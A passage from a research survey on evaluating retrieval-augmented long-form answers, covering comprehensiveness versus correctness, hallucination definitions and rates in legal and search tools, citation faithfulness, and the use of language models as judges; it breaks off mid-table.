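That pattern doesn't prove that errors cause more errors, because a model can make mistakes throughout a hard problem. The scoring may also strengthen the pattern, since an item counts as correct only if it is in the right position. A model that skips one number in a matrix may lose credit for everything after it.

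Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task. They changed correct letters in a model's earlier output to wrong ones, or wrong letters to correct ones, and had the model produce the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance that the next letter would be correct by more than correcting errors raised it. The share of errors in the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with length alone, but 95 per cent of that fall came within about the first 67 letters.

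Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on biographies, putting an error in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The error had almost no effect on the remaining sentences, which had a precision of 91.2 per cent after the false opening and 90.8 per cent after the original one.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Every letter in the DNA task follows the same rule, so a run of wrong letters may lead the model to continue with the wrong rule. But an actor's films don't depend on his birthday, so a mistake about one need not lead to a mistake about the other. Answers from retrieved documents probably fall between these two cases. If an answer gives the wrong year for a city election, it may go on to name the wrong candidates, but a paragraph about the city's budget should be unaffected.

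### Why the trade-off can disappear between models

*Beyond Precision* (April 2026) found little sign that models with high recall have low precision, as they should if longer answers always sacrificed accuracy for coverage. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 200 requests from LongFact, a collection of requests for detailed answers on 38 topics, and compared each answer with facts from retrieved web pages.

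| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9 | 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6 | 44.4 |

Gemini had the highest recall and the lowest precision. It made about 60 claims per answer, compared with about 38 for GPT-4o mini. By a rough calculation, Gemini's answers each contained only about 2 more supported claims than GPT-4o mini's, and its recall was less than 2 points higher. Among the other five models, higher precision tended to go with higher recall.

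Jafari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is visible only in Gemini's very long outputs. It doesn't appear in all of Gemini's results. On biographies, where Gemini made 3.1 claims per reference fact, it had both the highest precision and the highest recall of the six.

These results are compatible with the decline that Zhao and colleagues measured. Zhao and colleagues changed the length of one model's answers, while Jafari and colleagues compared different models. A more capable model can do better on both measures, even if each model would become less accurate when asked to write more. A developer therefore can't use the pattern between models to predict what will happen if one system writes longer answers.

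Gemini may also have made fewer errors than its low precision suggests. LongFact questions had an average of only 7.4 reference facts each, so the retrieved pages may not have covered every true claim in a 60-claim answer.

### Caution costs detail

An answer can also be more correct because it leaves out whatever the model isn't sure about. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a less drastic form of caution, in which the model replaces an uncertain claim with a vaguer one. They measure how much information a claim contains by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

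$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of entities that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of entities of that type})}$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing the city with the country loses a little over a quarter of the information, but the vaguer claim is true whenever the precise one is, and it is often true when the precise one is false.

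Goren and colleagues compared making uncertain claims vaguer with deleting them, over a range of confidence thresholds. On biographies by five models, making claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them. The error rate, combined across different amounts of retained information, was 21 per cent lower on average.

In a pairwise comparison, an answer with vaguer claims might tie on breadth, because it still mentions the same aspects, but lose on depth. Deleting the claims could make it lose on both. Even so, human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer versions to the originals, although the strength of this preference varied between models.

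### When both criteria improve

Whether better retrieval helps with both criteria depends on what "better" means. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) compares two ways of selecting ten documents per question for the same language model, with everything else unchanged. One method uses the answer key to find documents that together contain as many expected facts as possible. The other estimates which documents would answer different parts of the question.

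| | Selected with answer key | Selected by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected facts in the documents (%) | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| Expected facts in the answer (%) | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Sentences supported by their citations (%) | 64.2 | 71.1 |

With the estimated selection, answers contained slightly more of the expected facts and were better supported, even though the selected documents contained fewer of those facts. Tu and colleagues suggest that a model may find it harder to combine documents with less in common in a short answer. Neither improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so this is only weak evidence that one change in retrieval can improve both criteria.

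Their other experiments show that a longer answer isn't necessarily more comprehensive. Asking for 18 sentences instead of 12 added no coverage. But coverage rose when the model listed the documents it had underused and wrote a new answer. After two rounds of this, the answers fully stated 42.4 per cent of the most important facts, up from 33.8 per cent, while the share of supported sentences fell from 70.3 to 66.1 per cent. Tu and colleagues see no net loss of support, partly because that fall isn't statistically significant. But with only about 50 questions, the data are also consistent with a fall of about 11 points.

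In another test, the model received the text of the facts it had missed. The share of available facts included in the answer rose from about 33 per cent to 77 per cent, while the share of supported sentences fell to 41 per cent. The added facts came from the answer key, so they were presumably true, but the model often couldn't match them to a document. An evaluator who used support as a substitute for correctness would have seen a sharp trade-off between comprehensiveness and correctness, even if few of the sentences were false.

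Revising an answer with the source at hand can make it both more comprehensive and more correct. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model revise summaries using a list of questions the summary didn't answer or facts it got wrong. For patents, coverage rose from 0.549 to 0.767 and consistency with the source rose from 0.820 to 0.875. For scientific papers, coverage rose by 10 per cent but consistency fell by 6 per cent. The gains may be somewhat inflated because the same measure guided and scored the revisions.

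In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), human judges found the corrected answers more comprehensive in about 60 per cent of cases and better overall in about 84 per cent. The judges considered factual precision in their overall vote but didn't vote on correctness separately.

### What judges notice

Anyone can see that an answer is longer, but finding an error takes knowledge or effort. Longer answers won more often in *Search Arena*. In *PARIKSHA*, people also slightly favoured the longer response, and this preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words.

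A judge who doesn't recognise that details are false can count them as coverage, even under the rules of Han and colleagues. This may have contributed to the near-tie on comprehensiveness between two of the models Stelmakh and colleagues tested.

The expert votes that Wu and Aji collected show that answers can rank differently on accuracy and helpfulness. The experts rated short correct answers higher for accuracy than longer ones with several major errors. But they rated the longer, faulty answers higher for helpfulness (1015 against 979), which included the depth of the answer. With that gap, the longer answers would win only about 55 per cent of comparisons, and the experts judged a small sample, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if experts notice errors but also give credit for detail that may be false.

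Length can also make an answer seem more correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. This bias should help a long answer win on both comprehensiveness and correctness, so if it still loses on correctness, the judges probably noticed real errors.

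In February 2023, a public demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues recount that such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier, and that Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. The sentence would have been true if it had left out the claim that the pictures were the first.

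Wu and Aji found that human judges generally didn't check facts thoroughly unless an error was glaring. Suppose one answer contains a single obvious error and its rival contains three plausible ones. A judge who notices only the obvious error will rate the rival as more correct, even though it contains more errors.

### Reading the two votes together

For each combination of results, the table lists explanations, along with checks that could help decide between them. A "tie" means the study found no clear difference.

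| Result for system A | Possible explanations | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Wins both | A has better evidence or uses it better; or judges like its length or style and favour it on everything | Edit both answers to the same length and style, then repeat the votes |
| Wins comprehensiveness, loses correctness | A makes more claims of the same quality; its additional claims come from memory; or one striking error decided the vote | Compare errors per claim, check which errors lack support in the passages, and repeat the vote with the worst error corrected |
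| Wins correctness, loses comprehensiveness | A leaves out uncertain facts; or judges counted the rival's false details as coverage | Recount the expected facts in both answers, giving no credit for false claims |
| Wins comprehensiveness, ties on correctness | A's additional claims are just as accurate; judges missed the errors; or there were too few votes | Add known errors to some answers to see whether judges find them, and calculate the confidence interval |
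| Wins correctness, ties on comprehensiveness | A covers the same content with fewer errors; judges overlooked missing facts; or there were too few votes | Give judges a list of expected facts, and calculate the confidence interval |

The earlier hypothetical study, with win rates of 59 per cent on comprehensiveness and 53 per cent on correctness, belongs in the fourth row, so its organisers can't yet claim that the new system covers more without losing accuracy.

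Errors per claim are especially useful when a system wins on comprehensiveness and loses on correctness. If its longer answers average 1.2 errors in 40 claims and the other system's shorter answers average 0.3 in 10, both have an error rate of 3%, and the additional length explains the difference in error counts. If the averages are instead 2.2 errors in 20 claims and 0.2 in 10, the error rates are 11% and 2%, so the additional claims are less accurate. Shortening the longer answers would reduce the number of errors in both cases, but better retrieval is more likely to help in the second.

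Even with these checks, it can be hard to tell whether the retriever or the language model caused a difference. In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), one system's answers contained 26 per cent of the expected facts with one retrieval setup and 60 per cent with another, although both setups were among the stronger ones when tested alone. If two systems differ in both parts, developers can test each retriever with each language model. If one retriever leads to better answers with both models, the advantage probably comes from the retrieval.

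## What do these evaluations show about unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented answers?

To find out why an answer contains a bad claim, someone has to trace the claim back to the documents. The claim can go wrong in six places.

| What went wrong | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The retriever missed the right document | No retrieved passage answers the question |
| The model didn't read the document | The page is in the search results, but the model never opened it |
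| The model misread the document | A retrieved passage contradicts the claim |
| The model combined documents wrongly | Each part of the claim has a source, but the parts don't belong together |
| The document was outdated or false | A passage supports the claim, but a better source contradicts it |
| The model added the claim from memory | No passage mentions it |

Several of these can apply to one claim. For example, when the retriever finds nothing useful, the model may add a claim from memory. That claim may well be true, but nobody can confirm it from the documents.

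### Right passage, wrong winner

The answer about the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, has at least two of these faults. Stelmakh and colleagues print two relevant retrieved passages, and both report that Rick Kriseman beat Rick Baker in 2017. The model still named Baker as the winner, so it misread its evidence. The next sentence of the answer correctly states that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction without seeing any source.

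The supposed election in 2016 appears in neither passage, and the model seems to have invented it. The printed passages cover only 2017, so the winners from 2013 and 2009 may be missing because the retriever didn't find them.

Another question from the same collection is about who married "the mother of dragons," Daenerys Targaryen in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The retriever found passages about her marriage to Khal Drogo, but also one about a character in a different series, *The Last Dragon Chronicles*. The model combined them and answered that the mother of dragons in *A Song of Ice and Fire* is Liz Pennykettle, who makes clay dragons and sells them at pottery fairs.

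The answers also left out facts that the passages contained. The retriever's top passage contained 45.0 per cent of the expected short answers on average, but the model given only this passage included 33.6 per cent of them in its answers. Some of that loss occurred because the answers were shorter, averaging 63 words to the passages' 197. When the model received all the necessary material, including the short answers, it included 88.7 per cent. For this 2022 system, missing evidence therefore probably caused more omissions than poor use of the evidence it had.

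### The same documents, different models

In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the model from that of the documents. For each of 100 questions from ELI5, they gave several models the same three or four snippets of about 100 words each. Three people then labelled every sentence of the answers as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the snippets. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71).

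| Model | Documents chosen by | Supported (%) | Partly supported (%) | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT | 85 | 4 | 11 |
| Alpaca | WebGPT | 61 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 73 | 7 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | No documents | 22 | 8 | 70 |
| Alpaca | No documents | 23 | 6 | 71 |

In the last two rows, the labels compare the answers with WebGPT's documents, which the models weren't given. The documents still supported more than a fifth of the sentences. Support therefore doesn't prove that a model used a document, because the fact may have come from its training.

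Given the same documents, Alpaca wrote about ten times as many unsupported sentences as WebGPT. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer from retrieved documents makes it more faithful to them. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because WebGPT was 25 times the size of Alpaca and had chosen these documents itself.

The number of unsupported sentences also depended on the documents. GPT-3.5 wrote nearly twice as many with documents chosen by people as with WebGPT's. In a check of 20 questions, WebGPT's documents had enough information to answer 17, while the documents chosen by people had enough for only 10.

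Chen and colleagues also gave the models documents about unrelated questions. An automatic checker found that WebGPT's documents supported about 34 per cent of GPT-3.5's sentences, whether the model received unrelated documents or none. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have mostly ignored irrelevant documents but used relevant ones. By contrast, the older system in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* hardly used its passages.

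To find causes, Chen and colleagues examined up to 30 unsupported sentences from each of the four settings with documents:

- **Retrieval failure (54 per cent):** the documents didn't contain the answer to the question.
- **Hallucinated facts (72 per cent):** the sentence had content that the documents never mentioned.
- **Incorrect synthesis (14 per cent):** the model put together information from the documents wrongly.

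The first two figures add up to 126 per cent, so at least 26 per cent of the sentences had both problems. A better retriever might have prevented many of the additions from memory.

A claim could be labeled "hallucinated" here and still be true. One answer about the stock market correctly added that people can buy shares from a broker or through an online platform, but the documents only explained what shares are. The synthesis errors are more worrying because they are harder to spot. The documents for a question about earthquakes described the pattern of seismic waves that distinguishes nuclear explosions, and the model attributed it to natural earthquakes. Most of the model's sentence came word for word from the documents, so a check for shared wording would have missed the error.

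About 14 per cent of the apparent errors were labelling mistakes, so the rates in the table may be slightly too high. The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as any other sentence, perhaps because it often draws a general conclusion that no passage contains.

WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca are years out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison is still useful because it holds the documents fixed, which most evaluations of commercial products can't do.

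### What experts mark as errors

Lack of support is only one possible fault in a long answer. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had specialists in seven fields highlight errors in answers to 698 questions from Reddit. Each question came with the most popular human answer and one by GPT-4. The result is HaluQuestQA, a dataset with about 1,800 marked errors of five types:

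- **Question misconception:** the question itself assumes something false.
- **Factuality:** the answer contains a false statement.
- **Relevance:** part of the answer doesn't help.
- **Completeness:** the answer leaves out something important.
- **References:** an example, analogy or link is unhelpful.

Not all of the 1,800 errors are hallucinations. Both the people and GPT-4 did well on factuality and relevance, and worse on completeness and references. GPT-4 answered without retrieving documents, and some of its web links were wrong or invented.

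Sachdeva and colleagues then trained a model to point out incomplete sentences and had another model rewrite the answers accordingly. The earlier figures of about 60 per cent for comprehensiveness and 84 per cent for overall preference are averages of three very different results, each from about 50 questions.

| Source of the questions | Rewritten answer more comprehensive (%) | Tie on comprehensiveness (%) | Rewritten answer preferred overall (%) |
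|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| *ASQA* | 18 | 82 | 60 |
| ELI5 | 62 | 38 | 100 |

On *ASQA*, where trained writers wrote the original answers, the rewriting rarely added coverage. A 60–40 split over 50 questions could be due to chance. The model that criticised the answers invented web references in about 20 per cent of its test outputs. Generating 20 versions of each criticism and keeping the most consistent one halved that rate.

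### Legal research tools in spring 2024

Retrieval makes invented links less likely because the system has real documents to link to, but those documents may not support the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they do in three commercial products that answer legal questions. The researchers published their 202 questions in a public registry before testing, and people with legal expertise graded every response by hand. A fourth person, who saw only the written criteria, graded a sample of 48 responses and agreed with the other graders on 85 per cent of them.

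The grading separates correctness from grounding. A response is incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct response is grounded if its key statements cite legal sources that back them and apply to the question. It is misgrounded if the citations don't do so, and ungrounded if there are none. Magesh and colleagues then sort the responses into three groups:

- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
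- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.

This study counted a response as correct even if it correctly answered only half of a question, so the study doesn't measure comprehensiveness. "Incomplete" here doesn't mean that facts are missing.

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses (%) | Average words |
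|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41 | 25 | 33 | 45 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | 17–19 | 47–50 | 175 |

(The ranges for Ask Practical Law AI reflect rounding and a later recheck of the labels. The fifth column is a calculation from the other figures.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often across all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI mostly avoided errors by not giving a full answer, and nearly half of the full answers it did give were hallucinated. Reporting only the share of hallucinated responses would have made the two products look equally reliable.

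Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, but length probably explains only part of its higher error rate. Lexis+ AI had an error rate of 21 per cent with answers of 219 words. If its answers were as long as Westlaw's, at 350 words, and it made errors at the same rate per word, that figure would rise to about 31 per cent, still well below Westlaw's 45 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and had an error rate similar to Westlaw's.

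*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in the online legal research and technology journal LLRX, reports that GPT-4, which answered from memory, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions. The difference between this rate and the products' rates isn't purely an effect of retrieval. The products may use other models, and GPT-4 was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to give some answers it would otherwise have qualified.

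The products display the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the responses to look for causes. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a product's hallucinated responses, and one response can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI (%) | Westlaw (%) | Ask Practical Law AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
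| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Went along with a user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Lexis+ AI seems to have failed more often at finding the right documents, and Westlaw's tool at interpreting them. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in content from the game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced. The percentages are rough, because Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each had only about 35 hallucinated responses. Magesh and colleagues also couldn't see which parts of a document the model had received, so some apparent misreadings may have come from a badly chosen excerpt.

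Sources that don't apply are a particular problem in law, because a court decision can be real and relevant but no longer valid. Ask Practical Law AI stated that abortion cases use the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, even though the title of one article it cited mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. Westlaw's tool sometimes took a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after generating the text and left out any case flagged as invalid, which would have made the statements most likely to be wrong the hardest to check.

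The figures describe the products as they were from March to May 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the tested versions appear to be old. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates weren't estimates for everyday legal work even in 2024.

### Search results that a model doesn't open

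Newer systems often run their own searches and decide which results to read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested how well such systems do this, using 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. A model that relies on memory will give the old value, so this kind of error is easy to recognise.

On 8 August 2026, for example, a model had to check the claim that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. The claim was false because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim and attributed it to PayPal's website, where an outdated article named Chriss as chief executive.

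In the controlled part of the study, seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each fact, always including the page with the current value. Search raised every configuration's accuracy in checking claims, by 27 to 42 percentage points, and they correctly answered 85.8 to 95.4 per cent of the simple open questions they attempted. But the share of cases in which they opened no page and relied on snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results, ranged from 2.6 to 76.0 per cent.

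| | Snippets only (%) | Opened a page but didn't cite it (%) | Opened and cited a page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Unfaithful citations | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

A citation is "unfaithful" here if the cited page contradicts the answer. The PayPal answer was false, but its citation could count as faithful if the old article supported the answer.

The table combines models of different quality, so it doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors. The small model qwen3-8b opened no page in 76.0 per cent of cases and had the highest rate of unfaithful citations, at 9.4 per cent, but it might have made many errors even if it had opened more pages.

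An experiment on 50 outdated claims about sport gives stronger evidence. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed 14 of them. When the page was already in its input, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. But qwen3-8b endorsed 8 of 49 even with the page in its input, down from 16, so having the right page doesn't always prevent a model from endorsing an outdated claim.

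Walters and colleagues investigated the remaining failures with methods that estimate which answer a model ranks highest at each layer of its network. One test prompt stated that the footballer Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United but included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. When two of the three models failed on prompts like this, they ranked the new club above the old one until the final layers, where the order reversed. The evidence had therefore influenced these models, but it didn't determine their answers. The analysis doesn't establish what causes the failures.

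Walters and colleagues chose facts that had recently changed, so these percentages are not general error rates. For facts that hadn't changed, the rate of unfaithful citations ranged from 0 to 4.0 per cent.

### Real pages that don't back the answer

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied citations in longer answers to practical questions. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They then downloaded the cited pages and used GPT-4o mini to grade 761,495 citations.

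By these grades, 30.6 per cent of citations distorted or invented what the page contained, and 27.1 per cent used an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0 per cent) but misrepresented the page in 42.3 per cent of its citations. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented the page in only 12.3 per cent, but 30.1 per cent of its sources were unsuitable. An unsuitable source may still be correct, so the second measure reflects the risk of error more than actual error.

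GPT-4o mini's judgements agreed well with people's on samples of 200 citations for each measure, with kappas of 0.79 or higher. The downloads are a greater concern, because Seo and colleagues obtained the pages for only 63.2 per cent of citations. They argue that the true failure rates are probably higher, because forums and similar sites blocked many downloads. That makes sense for unsuitable sources, but less clearly for distortion, because a well-supported claim could look invented if the download contained only part of the page. Most citations were either fully supported or apparently fabricated, and incomplete downloads could also produce that pattern.

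The most alarming figure is the share of people who would encounter at least one misleading citation, given as up to 96 per cent in the abstract and up to 90 per cent in the main text. A share this high is almost inevitable when answers contain many citations. Answers average 6.8 graded citations, and each citation has a 30.6 per cent chance of distorting its source. If these errors were independent, about 92 per cent of answers would contain at least one.

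Seo and colleagues also report that differences between providers explain 88 to 96 per cent of the variation in citation quality, and they suspect that the models' search systems are the cause. With ten models from five companies, grouping by company would explain about 44 per cent of the variation even if quality were random, and the reported figures are well above that. But models from one company also share training methods, so the comparison can't show that search is responsible.

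### How the definition changes the rate

Seo and colleagues report a 30.6 per cent citation failure rate in *Verified Misguidance*, about 13 times the 2.3 per cent that Walters and colleagues found when models opened and cited a page. The studies used different questions, graders and definitions of failure. Seo and colleagues count a citation as a failure if the page lacks the claim, whereas Walters and colleagues count it only if the page contradicts the answer.

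The table applies three of the definitions to the same four claims, assuming that no other retrieved document covers them.

| Claim | Unsupported (Chen and colleagues) | Hallucinated (Magesh and colleagues) | Unfaithful citation (Walters and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without a citation | Yes | No | No |
| True, citing a page about something else | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outdated, citing an old page that supports it | No | Yes | No |
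| False, citing a page that contradicts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies have used even narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true if it means only that the links lead to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a working link to a real case by a different judge.

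Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect of the definition while keeping the answers the same. Three small models each answered 300 questions that came with short reference answers. A person labelled all 900 answers, and language models labelled them again under two definitions:

- **Faithfulness:** an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to back any of its claims.
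- **Factual correctness:** an answer is hallucinated if any claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false.

Suppose the question is who won the 2017 election in St. Petersburg and the reference answer is "Rick Kriseman". A model's answer is that Kriseman won with 51.62 per cent of the vote. That answer is a hallucination under the first definition, because the percentage isn't in the reference answer, but not under the second.

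The human labels followed the second definition. The table compares them with those of two language models.

| Answers by | Person, factual (%) | GPT-5.4, faithfulness (%) | GPT-5.4, factual (%) | Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness (%) | Claude Opus 4.7, factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45 | 81 | 47 | 48 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 79 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 99 | 59 | 54 | 52 |

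With GPT-5.4, changing the definition shifted the hallucination rate by 34 to 42 percentage points for the same answers. The rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to have accepted true additions under both definitions. Two studies could therefore use the same instructions and still report very different rates.

The effect is probably smaller for retrieval-augmented answers. The references in this study were so short that almost any extra detail went beyond them, while a set of retrieved passages supports many more claims. Valjakka and colleagues also point out that evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation often want to measure faithfulness to the documents. It is a mistake, however, to report that measurement as the share of false answers.

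### Current error rates

Developers' own figures should be read with the same care. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found that about 0.8 per cent of claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model since superseded, were incorrect, and that 5.8 per cent of its responses had at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response contains many claims. The test prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so neither figure is specific to long answers from retrieved documents.

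For newer models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged. These cases can test whether a new model still makes known mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes in general, because users flag only what they notice and flagged cases are more likely than average to produce errors. Estimating the current error rate for long answers with search would require checking every claim in the answers to a random sample of real questions.

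### What a paired vote can and can't reveal about hallucination

A vote on correctness can show which of two systems seems to produce worse answers, but it can't give a rate. Suppose a share *a* of system A's answers and a share *b* of system B's contain a hallucination, independently of each other. Judges notice every one, prefer the clean answer when only one is clean, and otherwise call a tie. With ties counted as half a win, A's win rate is

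$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}$$

A's win rate depends only on the difference between the shares of A's and B's answers that contain hallucinations. It is 58 per cent if the shares are 17 per cent for A and 33 per cent for B, and also if they are 1 and 17 per cent.

Reporting wins, losses and ties separately doesn't fully solve the problem:

| Hallucination rate, A and B (%) | A wins (%) | B wins (%) | Ties (%) |
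|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 17 | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| 17 and 33 | 27 | 11 | 61 |
| 67 and 83 | 27 | 11 | 61 |

The last two rows are identical, even though the pair of systems in the third row is far less reliable. Most ties in the second row are between two answers without hallucinations, while most in the third are between two hallucinated answers. An option to mark both answers as bad would distinguish the two pairs, because judges would use it in about 6 per cent of comparisons in the second row and 56 per cent in the third.

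If judges noticed a hallucination in only one in five of the answers that contained one, the win rate in the second row would fall from 58 to about 52 per cent. Citations meant to help judges can also mislead them. In *Search Arena*, users seemed to favour answers with more irrelevant citations.

Votes are even less useful for identifying the causes of errors. The answer about St. Petersburg would probably lose to a correct one whether the retriever had missed the right page, the model had misread it or the page itself was wrong. A developer would have to fix a different part of the system in each case. With little extra work, organisers can save the retrieved passages and a record of the pages the model opened for every answer. Someone can then trace the claims in a random sample of answers, including some that won their comparisons, since those can contain errors too.

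## Can language models replace the human judges?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a model judge instead. For CrowdRAG-25, GPT-4o was far cheaper than people, but its verdicts matched theirs only slightly more often than chance. Other studies report much closer agreement. Agreement depends on what the judge has to decide, which answers it compares and whose verdicts count as right.

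### Prompts and answer order

A prompt that asks a model to choose between two answers usually contains the question, both answers, a definition of the criterion and a format for naming the winner. Some prompts add the retrieved passages or a reference answer. The prompts in *Demo*, the long COVID project, also include one worked example, rules for declaring a tie, and instructions on handling differences in length and order.

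Such instructions may not remove a preference for whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 questions. It picks A in both orders on 45, B in both orders on 25, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30.

| Order of the answers | A's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| A always first | 75 |
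| A always second | 45 |
| Both orders, with reversals counted as ties | 60 |

Choosing the order at random for each question also gives about 60 per cent on average, but it doesn't show that 30 of the verdicts depended on the order.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of research reports and found that GPT-5.5 reversed its choice of winner in 6.3 per cent of comparisons when the order of the two reports was swapped. The rate was 13.0 per cent for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

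*LFQA-HP-1M* reports a less informative measure, the change in a judge's accuracy after a swap. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by half a point, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's and Llama 4 Scout's fell by about two points. But if a swap turns twenty right verdicts into wrong ones and twenty wrong ones into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though forty verdicts have changed.

### Why human agreement is the benchmark

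Evaluators usually measure a model judge by how often it picks the same winner as a person, sometimes corrected for chance. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a tool for analysing such evaluations, cites agreement of over 80 per cent for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. To interpret that figure, readers need to know how often two people agree on the same pairs. If two people agree 80 per cent of the time, the model does about as well as another person, but if they agree 95 per cent of the time, it does much worse.

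Suppose two people each pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, with no ties, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 68 per cent of pairs of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect judge would agree with either of them only 80 per cent of the time, because it wouldn't repeat their mistakes. A model judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and agreement near 100 per cent with either person would mean it was repeating that person's mistakes.

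The calculation fails if people and models share a bias. *InspectorRAGet* points out that human and model judges on MT-Bench both tended to prefer longer answers, so some of their agreement may come from this shared preference.

### Scores for 2,079 answers

Xian and colleagues had people rate individual answers for correctness and informativeness, and compared the ratings with automatic scores. Seven language models answered ambiguous questions from *ASQA*, open-ended Yahoo! Answers questions from ANTIQUE, and factual questions based on Wikipedia from WikiEval. People rated 2,079 of the 5,236 answers, with a reference answer beside each one.

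The table shows Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the answers. Each figure averages the correlations for the seven models. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's, and BERTScore measures how similar their meanings are.

| Automatic score | *ASQA* | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
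| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, general instructions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
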